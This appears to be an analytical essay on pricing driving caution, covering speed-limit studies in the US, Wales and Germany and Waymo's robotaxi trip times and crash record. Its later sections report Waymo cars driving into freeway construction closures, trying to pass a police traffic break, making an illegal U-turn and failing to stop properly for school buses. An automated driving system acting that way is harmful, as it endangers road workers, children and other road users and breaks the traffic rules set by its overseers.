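A driver who valued a statistical life at $6.0 million or less gained from going faster. Society gained only if that value was $0.9 million or less, or $2.0 million or less when van Benthem left out the uncertain effects of pollution on adults. The Environmental Protection Agency's value was about $7.4 million in the same dollars. A driver who held exactly that value would have lost slightly, but many drivers hold lower values and would have gained. For society, the costs were two to seven times the benefits.

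The break-even figures depend heavily on the value placed on time. When van Benthem valued personal travel time at 60 percent of the wage, as federal guidance then advised, the figure fell to $0.08 million for society and $2.36 million for the driver. On that assumption, most drivers, too, would have been better off at the old speed.

Pollution also explains much of the gap, but that pollution came from the cars of the 1980s. The Regulatory Review's *Do Lower Speed Limits Cost Society Less?* notes that safer and more efficient cars may have reduced the external costs since then. Van Benthem expected that raising a limit from 55 to 65 mph would cause little extra pollution today, though he expected larger effects between 65 and 85 mph. Crash costs alone were still enough to make the higher limit a net loss. With pollution and fuel left out, the break-even VSL was $3.70 million, half the agency's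 figure.

He concluded that the best limit on these roads was slightly below 55 mph. Below 55, driving slower saves little fuel and does little to reduce pollution, and each further cut in the limit probably prevents fewer crashes than the one before.

### Wales's 20 mph default

Lower speeds add more time per mile on city streets, where the people at risk are often on foot. On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit on restricted roads, mostly streets with regular lighting, from 30 to 20 mph. The length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to 13,000 km (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*).

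The Welsh Government had priced the change beforehand. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) includes these estimates for the first 30 years.

| Effect | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Longer journeys | £6.35 billion lost | £2.75 to £8.88 billion |
| Fewer casualties | £1.39 billion gained | £0.48 to £2.49 billion |
| More walking and cycling | £0.51 billion gained | £0.19 to £0.95 billion |

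Signs and other set-up costs came to £32.5 million, and the gain from lower emissions was about £5 million. In total, the measured benefits were 30p for every £1 of cost, or £58 for every £1 if the value of lost time is left out. The minister still declared that the benefits justified the costs. Officials noted that they had not priced several possible benefits, such as less noise and stronger communities, but thought these would be unlikely to close the gap in the central case.

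The hours-per-life method gives a much worse rate here than on American interstates. Officials expected the average person to lose about 1.1 minutes a day, which for roughly 3.1 million people adds up to some 21 million hours a year, or about 620 million over 30 years. They expected the limit to prevent between 40 and 440 deaths in that time, or one for every 1.4 million to 16 million hours lost. This comparison is unfair to the policy because injuries make up a far larger share of the harm on slow streets, and officials also expected 1,800 to 3,900 fewer serious injuries. Hours per life is a useful summary for a fast rural road, but it is misleading for a residential street, where an analyst should add up all the crash harm.

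#### What happened to casualties

Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh Parliament's research service, combines 20 and 30 mph roads so that the comparison covers the same streets before and after the limit changed. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, casualties on those roads fell by 23.8 percent in Wales and 5.2 percent in England, and rose by 3.1 percent in Scotland. Casualties on other Welsh roads rose by 4.4 percent. All figures are based on four-quarter averages, which smooth out the seasons.

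Casualties on these roads have continued to fall. Police recorded 378 from April to June 2026, down from 584 in the same months of 2023, though the figures are provisional. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* reports a 19 percent drop in collisions on all Welsh roads in one year, so something besides the limit may also be helping. People in cars have benefited most. About 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026).

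Serious injuries are harder to track because police have changed how they record them. In 2023, Dyfed-Powys Police switched to a system that classes more injuries as serious. The number of people killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 11 percent without a correction for such changes, and by 17.4 percent with one. *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* (Peters, 2026) reports that statisticians have also queried the injury records of South Wales Police. The political party Reform wants to scrap the limit, citing 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in 2025, according to *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026). That total covers all of Wales, including faster roads that kept their old limits.

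These results are roughly what officials forecast. They expected 1,800 to 3,900 fewer serious injuries over 30 years, or 60 to 130 a year. Welsh 30 mph roads had 485 serious casualties in 2010, so the forecast fall was around 12 to 27 percent, which includes the corrected 17.4 percent. For the policy to break even on the official prices, the safety benefit would have to be more than four times the forecast, and the casualty figures show no sign of a benefit that large.

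#### How much time Wales lost

The effect on journey times is much less certain than the effect on casualties. Officials assumed that average speeds on the affected roads would fall by 2.7 mph and that journeys would take 9 percent longer. If journeys took only 3 percent longer and the safety benefit stayed the same, the policy would break even. Modelling of four routes produced journey time increases of 0.3 to 6.7 percent, while a study of three bus routes found increases of 5, 8 and 12 percent. In the pilot areas, the Welsh Government (2023) reported minimal effects on journey times.

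Drivers have only partly complied. In winter 2024–25, 54 percent of vehicles travelled at 24 mph or less, according to *Wales' first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025), published by the European Transport Safety Council. It summarises results from Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025), which tracks speeds and journey times. The Welsh Government (2026) said in May that nobody had yet decided whether its traffic-volume data were good enough to use. An independent evaluator was to examine them from October 2026, and the final evaluation is due in 2029.

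Whether the policy pays for itself depends partly on how the lost minutes are valued, which even perfect measurements would not settle. Officials expected 95 percent of trips to lose less than two minutes, and those trips account for 74 percent of the estimated time cost. Some researchers find that people place little or no value on such small amounts of time. If the official calculation ignored every loss under two minutes, the remaining time cost would be about £1.68 billion, and the policy would produce about £1.11 of benefits for every £1 of cost.

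British practice is also to value every minute equally. Losing a minute on each of 600 trips a year adds up to ten hours, and ignoring such losses while counting equally small cuts in crash risk would bias the result towards caution.

Slowing traffic further gave worse value in the official estimates. If drivers had actually slowed from 30 to 20 mph, the benefits would have fallen to 18p per £1. By a rough calculation from the published totals, the safety benefit alone would have fallen from about 22p to 15p. The first few miles per hour of caution give better value than the last few because each extra 1 mph cut loses more time as a car gets slower, while the remaining crashes become fewer and less severe.

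### The German motorway debate

Germany has no general speed limit on its motorways, only a recommendation of 130 km/h (81 mph), although many stretches have local limits. Researchers can therefore compare roads with and without limits in the same country. Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75* (2025) describes a study by the economist Maike Metz-Peeters, who divided about half the network into 500-metre sections and gathered data on crashes, traffic, weather and road conditions from 2017 to 2019. She used an algorithm to look for sections that were alike except for their speed limit.

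A limit of 120 km/h (75 mph) was associated with 35 percent fewer fatal crashes, 26 percent fewer crashes with severe injuries and 9 percent fewer with minor injuries. Metz-Peeters considers these estimates conservative because authorities tend to put limits on dangerous stretches, which would make limits look less effective than they are. This reasoning fails if stretches with limits are safer for other reasons that the data do not capture.

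Extending the limit to every unrestricted section would prevent about 58 deaths and 904 serious injuries a year and save €216 million in crash costs. Metz-Peeters warns that a national limit might work differently from a local one. Drivers might slow down everywhere, or they might stop treating a limit as a sign of danger ahead, which could increase crashes on stretches that already have limits.

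In an older trial, from 1974 to 1977, researchers set a mandatory 130 km/h limit on part of nearly 1,900 miles of motorway and left the rest with the recommended speed. Injury crashes fell by about 10 percent, and deaths and severe injuries by about 20 percent. taz's *Tempolimit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the crash researcher Siegfried Brockmann estimated that the same limit would now prevent 70 to 90 deaths a year, or 25 to 30 percent of motorway deaths.

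Researchers agree on the deaths but not on the total welfare effect. Stefan Gössling and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a 130 km/h limit would bring a welfare gain of €951 million a year, including €293 million from lower carbon emissions, according to Carbon Brief. They valued drivers' lost time at about €1.05 billion a year and their fuel savings at €766 million. Drivers would therefore lose a net €290 million or so, while the rest of society would gain more than that. Van Benthem found the same pattern in the United States.

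Sieg, in *Speed limit on the German Autobahn*, disputes this calculation. The study counts the fuel tax that drivers stop paying as a saving, but the government loses the same amount, and correcting for this cuts the gain by about €378 million. Sieg also argues that the study underestimated the cost of lost time by about as much as the remaining gain, which would leave almost no gain. He also objects to counting the money people save by driving less without subtracting the consumer surplus they lose. The peer-reviewed *A commentary on “The economic cost of a 130 kph speed limit in Germany”* likewise rejects the study as a basis for judging whether a limit is efficient.

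The price put on a life may matter as much as any of these corrections. At the American VSL of $14.2 million, the 58 deaths in Metz-Peeters's estimate would be valued at about $820 million, more than three times the German calculation's total for deaths and injuries. A government using American prices could find that safety benefits alone justify a limit, while one using German prices would have to rely on fuel and carbon savings.

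Hesse (2026) reports in *Tempolimit auf Autobahnen* that the federal transport minister, Steffen Bilger, doubts an autobahn speed limit would save much carbon, because high fuel prices and cruise control have already led many people to drive more slowly. If he is right, a limit would also add less travel time than critics fear. Crash researchers have proposed a one-year nationwide trial, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Tempolimit in BW?: Forscher schlagen großen Tempolimit-Test vor*. Such a trial could measure both the carbon saved and the time lost.

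### How people misjudge the time that speed saves

All these calculations use the hours that travellers actually gain or lose. People who choose a speed, or vote on a limit, use the hours they think they will gain. The time saved by speeding up from *v₁* to *v₂* over a distance *d* is:

time saved = d/v₁ − d/v₂

Over ten miles, going from 20 to 30 mph saves ten minutes, while going from 60 to 70 mph saves less than a minute and a half. Many people overestimate the time they save by speeding up when they are already going fast and underestimate it when they are going slowly. Psychologists call this the time-saving bias.

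Overestimating the time saved by speeding up gives motorists a reason to drive faster on freeways than their own interests justify. Van Benthem's comparison of private and social costs is based on correctly calculated time savings. A driver who expects to save five minutes but saves only one may accept a risk that the real saving doesn't justify. That driver's choices would also make their time seem more valuable to them than it is.

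States may have overestimated the time they would save by raising speed limits in 1987, which weakens inferences about the value of a statistical life (VSL) from their choice. A state that took the new limits at face value would have expected driving ten miles at 65 instead of 55 mph to save about 100 seconds. Traffic sped up by only 2.5 mph, which saves about 23 seconds at around 61 mph. A state that expected to save four times as much time as it did could have accepted the change with a VSL four times as high as Ashenfelter and Greenstone's ceiling.

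People tend to overestimate the time lost by driving slower at high speeds and underestimate it at low speeds, so robotaxi riders' complaints may be a poor guide to lost time. A rider may resent a car that stays at 60 mph on the freeway while others pass at 65, although this adds only 23 seconds over five miles. Driving at 20 instead of 25 mph on five miles of open city street adds three minutes and may attract less notice. Traffic lights and queues reduce the city delay, because a car that reaches a red light later waits there for less time. Robotaxi apps can correct for the bias by showing the arrival time before a rider books, so that the rider compares minutes instead of speeds.

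### What carries over to a self-driving car

Human drivers adjust only partly to a new speed limit. In van Benthem's data, each 1 mph added to the limit raised speeds by 0.3 to 0.4 mph. A robotaxi set to drive 5 mph slower does so wherever the road is clear, so its riders lose much more time than human drivers would under a 5 mph lower limit. The safety effect of each 1 mph change in the robotaxi's set speed should also be larger than that of a 1 mph change in the limit. An analyst applying these results to robotaxis should therefore use the change in actual speed, not the change in the limit.

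A change in the speed limit also affects all the traffic on a road at once. The American evidence comes from roads where traffic sped up together, so it cannot show what happens when one cautious car travels 10 mph slower than the cars around it.

Human drivers are tempted to go too fast because they keep the time they save and pass part of the crash costs to others. A robotaxi company, which chooses the speed for its riders, may instead drive too slowly from society's point of view. It bears crash costs through claims, lost permits and bad publicity, but its riders' lost time hurts it only to the extent that they book fewer rides or pay less. An electric robotaxi also has no exhaust fumes, which made the largest difference to van Benthem's social total.

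#### A different curve from speed to harm

The hardest thing to carry over is the relationship between speed and crashes. The Welsh officials used a power law, in which harm changes with speed raised to some power *k*:

harm at new speed = harm at old speed × (new speed ÷ old speed)ᵏ

When *k* is 4, driving 5 percent slower cuts harm by about 19 percent. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's results, a 35 percent rise in deaths for a 4 percent rise in speed, imply a *k* between 7 and 8. Impact energy alone cannot explain such a steep rise, because it grows only with the square of speed. Van Benthem notes that faster cars are also harder to control and give their drivers less time to avoid a collision. A machine that reacts quickly and never gets tired might do better on both. The officials in Wales similarly warned that self-driving cars could make crashes at higher speeds relatively less frequent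 and less severe, which their estimates did not reflect.

Reaction time alone has a modest effect on how many collisions a car avoids by slowing down. Waymo's stopping distances of 86 feet at 30 mph and 110 feet at 35 mph assume a reaction time of 0.7 seconds. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked equally hard would need 121 and 151 feet. Slowing from 35 to 30 mph saves the human from hitting something that appears 121 to 151 feet ahead, and saves the Waymo from hitting something that appears 86 to 110 feet ahead. Those ranges are 30 and 24 feet long, so slowing down prevents about four-fifths as many of these collisions for the Waymo as for the human. Most of the extra stopping distance at 35 mph comes from braking, which is the same for both.

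The larger difference is probably in the other crashes. A lower limit gives drivers who are drunk, distracted or following too closely more room for mistakes. A robotaxi makes few mistakes of those kinds, so the extra room helps it less. Driving slower also does little to stop another driver from hitting it while it waits at a light.

If a machine causes less harm at every speed, the best speed for it is higher. Adding the cost of time per mile to the cost of crashes per mile gives:

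cost per mile = w/v + H(v/v₀)ᵏ

Here *w* is the value of an hour, *v* is the speed, and *H* is the crash harm per mile at a reference speed *v₀*. The cost is lowest at the speed where going slightly faster would save time worth exactly as much as the harm it adds. That best speed is proportional to *H* raised to the power −1/(*k*+1). With *k* at 4, halving the harm at every speed raises the best speed by 15 percent, so a street where 30 mph was best for human drivers would have a best speed of about 34 mph for a self-driving car. Cutting the harm by 80 percent raises it to about 41 mph. These figures leave out the legal limit, the discomfort of pedestrians and the effect on other traffic, and *k* for a self-driving car is unknown. But they show why a company cannot justify very slow driving just by citing evidence that slowing down is worthwhile for human drivers.

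The hours-per-life method is still useful for testing whether a car should drive at 30 instead of 35 mph. The slower speed adds about 17 seconds a mile, or 476,000 hours over 100 million miles with one rider in the car. At the federal value of $21.80 an hour, that time is worth about $10.4 million. The slower speed is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much crash harm over the same distance, equal to about three-quarters of a death or a larger number of injuries.

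## Trip times, driving style and crashes of robotaxis in service

Waymo has carried passengers for long enough to provide direct evidence of how long its trips take and how often its cars crash. Data from human drivers can only suggest how a cautious robotaxi will perform. Waymo has also made its cars more cautious at some times and less at others, which gives analysts a chance to see how caution affects trip times and crashes.

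### Fifty trips in Los Angeles

In 2024 Forbes compared Waymo with UberX and Lyft on 50 trips in Los Angeles, on various routes from morning to evening. According to Futurism, the average trip took 33 minutes 58 seconds by Waymo and 15 minutes 20 seconds with a human driver. Waymo's car took 7.2 minutes to reach the customer, compared with 3.4 for the others, and its fare was higher.

If a passenger's time is valued at $21.80 an hour in the car and $26 an hour waiting for it, the extra 18.6 minutes of riding cost about $6.77 and the extra 3.8 minutes of waiting about $1.65. The total is $8.42 a trip, before any difference in fare.

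Slow driving cannot explain most of this gap. Driving at 30 mph instead of 35 adds about 17 seconds a mile, so a car would have to go 65 miles to lose 18.6 minutes, far longer than any quarter-hour trip in Los Angeles. The more likely cause is the route, because Waymo did not take passengers on freeways then. Ten miles take ten minutes on a freeway at 60 mph but half an hour on city streets at an average of 20 mph.

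Fifty trips in one city is a small sample, and Forbes recorded the times the apps quoted at booking, not the actual trip times, so an app with optimistic estimates would have looked faster than it was. The testers also chose the trips. Someone who wants to cross Los Angeles and sees a quote of 34 minutes will probably take an Uber, so Waymo's actual riders are likely to make shorter, more local trips and lose less time than the test suggests. The cross-town riders who went elsewhere also add to the cost of caution, but that cost belongs under lost trips.

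Newer evidence on trip times is sparser and comes mostly from Waymo. When the company opened freeways to riders in November 2025, it said trips could take as little as half the time. Halving the 34 minutes in the Forbes test gives 17, within two minutes of the human-driven time, which is consistent with missing freeways causing most of the gap. But halving is the best case, and a two-mile ride across one neighbourhood gains nothing from freeways.

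### Freeways opened and closed

Waymo's freeway service was the first in the United States to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek. It lasted about six months. Waymo stopped it in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a passenger's post describing a car that "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and left the police behind.

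Potter writes that in June the company filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions. The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles, and the new software was meant to improve how the cars recognise a scene and choose a route, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the end of July.

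The fix did not work. The Route 101 incursion happened on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo that was trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the lanes behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November.

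The restriction covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, though Waymo can still test with trained specialists on board (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department gave no timeline. The national pause was still in force on 20 November, according to Anderson's *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (2026). In the cities that had freeway service from the start, riders could use it for about ten of its first twelve months.

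The conditions for a return cover only safety, but the pause also lengthens riders' trips. A 12-minute detour costs a rider $4.36 at the federal rate for travel time, so about 3.3 million detoured rides cost as much as one death at the federal value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. If each of those rides would have included ten miles of freeway, the lost time is worth one death for every 33 million freeway miles, or about three per 100 million. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Counting only riders' time, the pause is therefore worth its cost only if moving these cars from freeways to streets reduces fatal risk by more than twice the average driver's risk, or reduces injuries by an equivalent amount. Including lost trips would raise the cost of the pause, while including injuries to road workers, who have little protection from a car that drives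 through the cones, would raise its benefit.

Nobody outside Waymo can say whether the extra risk is that large. The company leaves freeways out of its published crash comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anything does not appear in crash statistics, so the department had to judge from near misses. Near misses are a reasonable basis for a temporary restriction, since waiting for enough collisions to measure would defeat its purpose, but they are a poor basis for deciding how long the restriction should last.

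Time is much easier to measure than risk. Waymo's freeway service changed on known dates, which affected trips that a freeway shortens but not trips within a neighbourhood or in the several cities that never had freeway service. Waymo could compare these groups, as researchers compared roads with and without a new speed limit, to learn how many minutes each rider lost. The drop in bookings would show how many people stopped using a robotaxi for those trips.

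The pauses are also a reason to look for narrower forms of caution. Waymo stopped all freeway driving because of trouble on a small fraction of freeway miles. If it could keep its cars away from planned closures, and hand control to a person whenever cones or patrol cars appeared, riders would keep most of the time saving. The July software was a step in that direction because it changed how the cars choose routes. Cars still drove into the closure in November, so a narrower rule helps only when the car can detect that it applies.

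### From polite to assertive

On city streets, Waymo changed how its cars drive instead of where they can go. Bindley gives several examples of the new "confidently assertive" style. In September 2025, two Waymos changed lanes at the same time in a San Francisco tunnel, in a zigzag formation, surprising the driver behind them, who had never seen anyone change lanes there. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

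Some passengers noticed the change, telling reporters that the cars hesitated less, passed closer to obstacles and accelerated harder when overtaking, according to EVMagz, which draws partly on German press coverage. The San Francisco rider who had refused to go downtown by Waymo, and who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in the cars, told Bindley that she now readily takes them there and finds them as agile as an Uber driver, though she sometimes thinks a pass was very close. Her account suggests that the change saved some time and also led riders to take some trips they had been avoiding.

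Research on how people treat self-driving cars gives some support to Waymo's argument that passive cars disrupt traffic. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one field experiment, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around a self-driving car, and concluded that the drivers were exploiting its defensive driving. Wen and colleagues also found shorter gaps behind self-driving cars in data released by Waymo.

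Millard-Ball explained the behaviour with game theory. When two drivers reach a narrow gap together, each wants to go first but holds back a little because the other might not yield. If one of them is certain to yield, the other does best by going first every time. A car that always yields can therefore wait a long time, and its wait grows as more people learn how it behaves. If the car sometimes goes first, other drivers have a reason to hold back again.

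The gap a robotaxi leaves on an open road matters less to its rider. If a 5-metre car moves into that gap and settles 15 metres behind the vehicle in front, the robotaxi has to drop back 20 metres to restore its distance, which adds about a second and a half at 30 mph. Ten such cut-ins would add 15 seconds to a trip. One double-parked van that the robotaxi will not pass can add several minutes, so the willingness to cross a double yellow line probably saved riders more time than any change in following distance.

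Some of the new behaviour was illegal. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. They could not issue a ticket because California law then had no provision for citing a driverless car. A resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop sign, though Waymo says its cars come to a full stop. Ludwick, the Waymo product director, would not discuss individual cases but said that traffic rules sometimes conflict, as when a car must either cross a double line or block the road.

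EVMagz also reported that Waymo planned a voluntary software recall over how its cars behaved near school buses. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may step out from behind it. A car that fails to stop saves its rider perhaps half a minute and puts a child at risk, which no sensible value of time could justify. But the recall does not show that the assertive driving style caused the failures. Even a cautious car can misread a bus's lights or stop arm, and the cars that drove into freeway closures also seem to have failed to recognize the closures rather than driven too assertively.

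Assertiveness and rule-breaking are therefore worth pricing separately. Going in turn at a four-way stop saves time without breaking a rule, while a forbidden U-turn saves the rider time by taking a risk that the city has decided against. An analyst has to decide whether to count the minutes saved by the U-turn as a benefit, which is the same awkward choice as whether to count the minutes that drivers gain by speeding.

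### The record over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix, slightly fewer in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
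|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower, or 357 fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower, or 55 fewer |

The comparison depends on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it serves, excluding freeways. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because Waymo counts a crash for each of its cars involved. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

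Federal researchers estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to include them. If it does so by dividing by 0.68, the benchmark without this adjustment would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo's own crashes need no such correction because federal rules require it to report them.

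The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and split their driving evenly, for an average of five. A robotaxi that does 80 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 6.8, not 5. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, using the miles its cars drive in each small area. Location has a large effect, with a benchmark of 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because annual mileage figures do not show when people drove.

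The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because they are part of the traffic that robotaxis join. That makes it the right comparison for a city asking whether roads become safer, but it overstates the robotaxi's advantage over an Uber with a sober driver. Waymo says no public data on crashes and mileage cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers well enough to build a benchmark. Insurance records offer a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises claims data over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92 percent below those of all human-driven cars and 90 percent below those of recent models with modern driver-assistance features, so newer cars evidently explain little of the gap.

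Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because crashes by human drivers are counted the same way in police data. A very cautious or very pushy robotaxi could therefore cause crashes that don't affect its crash rate. For example, a driver might brake for a hesitant robotaxi and be hit from behind by someone else, or swerve away from an assertive one into a parked car.

#### Which crashes remain

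The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and its cars had 15. Pedestrian injury crashes fell from an expected 93 to 7. Rear-end crashes fell only from an expected 169 to 88, and they now make up almost half of all injury crashes involving a Waymo.

In most of those, someone else probably hit the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined reports on several companies' driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck the driverless car about eight times as often as it struck them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Favarò and colleagues had found the same pattern in an early study of California test cars, where most crashes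 involved a self-driving car hit from behind while stopped or nearly stopped.

Being hit from behind could itself be a cost of caution, and so matters for pricing. A car that brakes sharply for a paper bag, or stops where people expect it to go, may make such a crash more likely. Jang found no sign of this in rear-end crashes, where driverless cars were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven cars in the same position. But when two vehicles travelling the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a human-driven one. Driverless cars apparently respond to trouble by stopping and letting the other vehicle come, which does not always prevent contact.

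#### What is too rare to measure

Pricing caution depends heavily on deaths, but Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. The company groups deaths with serious injuries and says it will report deaths separately once the mileage allows a statistical test. The published reductions imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected from human drivers. This is convincing evidence of a large difference, even though the company marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the police report. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

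Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations and include only crashes that humans caused, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as driving into a closed work zone.

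### Independent studies and their objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has no stake in Waymo's success, found a smaller advantage for Waymo on a broader measure, crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Its researchers reviewed federal reports of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 22 percent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

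The results vary by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. On its own page, Waymo reports injury crashes in San Francisco 90 percent below the benchmark. The two figures cover different years and different types of crashes, and the benchmark's weighting towards dense streets matters most in a city like San Francisco. Analysts should be wary of applying the national figure to a single city.

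The institute's main complaint is about the data. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Even for Waymo, the researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge severity by hand, a method that would not work for a much larger fleet.

Peer-reviewed work mostly finds automated vehicles safer than human drivers. Waymo's paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covers 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees wrote it, but others can check its methods and crash lists. The main exception is Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. It found the automated vehicles safer in most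 situations but about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The sample mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise, so the results are weak evidence about Waymo's cars.

Jang's most useful criticism is that about 52 percent of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger who could be injured. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those with a human driver. Counting only cars with passengers raised the 28 percent to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, a measure that does not depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by the same 82 percent.

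Empty miles matter for pricing because a traveller cares about the risk of a whole trip. Robotaxis drive about two miles for every mile with a passenger. If crashes are spread evenly over the fleet's mileage, each passenger mile carries the risk of both, or about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles of passenger travel. That is still some 65 percent below the human benchmark. Uber drivers also cover empty miles between customers, so counting empty miles is fully justified only when the alternative is the traveller's own car.

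The federal reports have two smaller problems. Operators tow their own cars whenever the software cannot resume driving, however light the damage, so towing is a poor sign of severity. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed the automated car hitting another vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classification agreed in only seven of them.

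### Did the new style change the crash rate?

Both independent studies stop at the end of 2024, before Waymo switched from polite to assertive driving, so the main record covering both periods is the company's own page. The switch otherwise seems well suited to a before-and-after comparison, because the company, software family and cities stayed the same.

An earlier version of Waymo's page covers 170.7 million miles through December 2025, with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. Subtracting its figures from those in the latest version, city by city and excluding Atlanta, leaves about 54 injury crashes over 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 0.59 per million. At face value, the cars became more assertive and had fewer injury crashes per mile.

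The drop could easily be due to chance. With so few crashes, the true rate in 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 40 percent below the earlier rate to 13 percent above it. The rate also varies by itself. In Waymo's figures through March 2026, with Atlanta included, it was about 0.69 in the first quarter and 0.53 in the second, and the shift to assertive driving came before both.

Even a clear drop in the crash rate would not isolate the effect of caution, because the change in driving style has no clear start date. Drivers were noticing it by September 2025 and the press reported it in December, so the "before" figures already include months of the new behaviour. Waymo also updates its software regularly and pools all versions in its published rates, and each update may also have improved the cars' perception and prediction. A better system that drives more boldly can crash less often than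 its predecessor and still crash more often than it would if it drove as cautiously as before.

The human benchmark also fell between the two versions of the page, from 3.90 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles overall and from 7.47 to 6.71 in San Francisco, perhaps because the fleet spread into quieter areas. Waymo's injury crash rate was 82 percent below the benchmark through 2025 and about 83 percent below it in the six months after. Waymo's researchers had reported an 80 percent reduction at 7.1 million miles, when the cars still drove politely. A large increase in danger from the new driving style should have shown up in these figures unless better software offset it, though a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

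A proper test would randomly assign some cars to drive politely and others assertively on the same days, with otherwise identical software. Waymo would need about 5 billion miles, split between the styles, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise in injury crashes from 0.67 per million miles. That would take about 25 years at the early 2026 pace of roughly 200 million miles a year. A 50 percent rise could be detected in a little over a year. Hard braking, near misses and light contacts are far more common than injuries, so counting them would give an answer sooner, but researchers would first have to establish that they rise and fall with injuries. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph, and it is not obvious that preventing those would prevent any of the serious ones.

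With the same random assignment, a company can learn within days how much time a cautious setting adds to trips, because every trip supplies a data point. It may need decades to learn exactly how many crashes the setting prevents.

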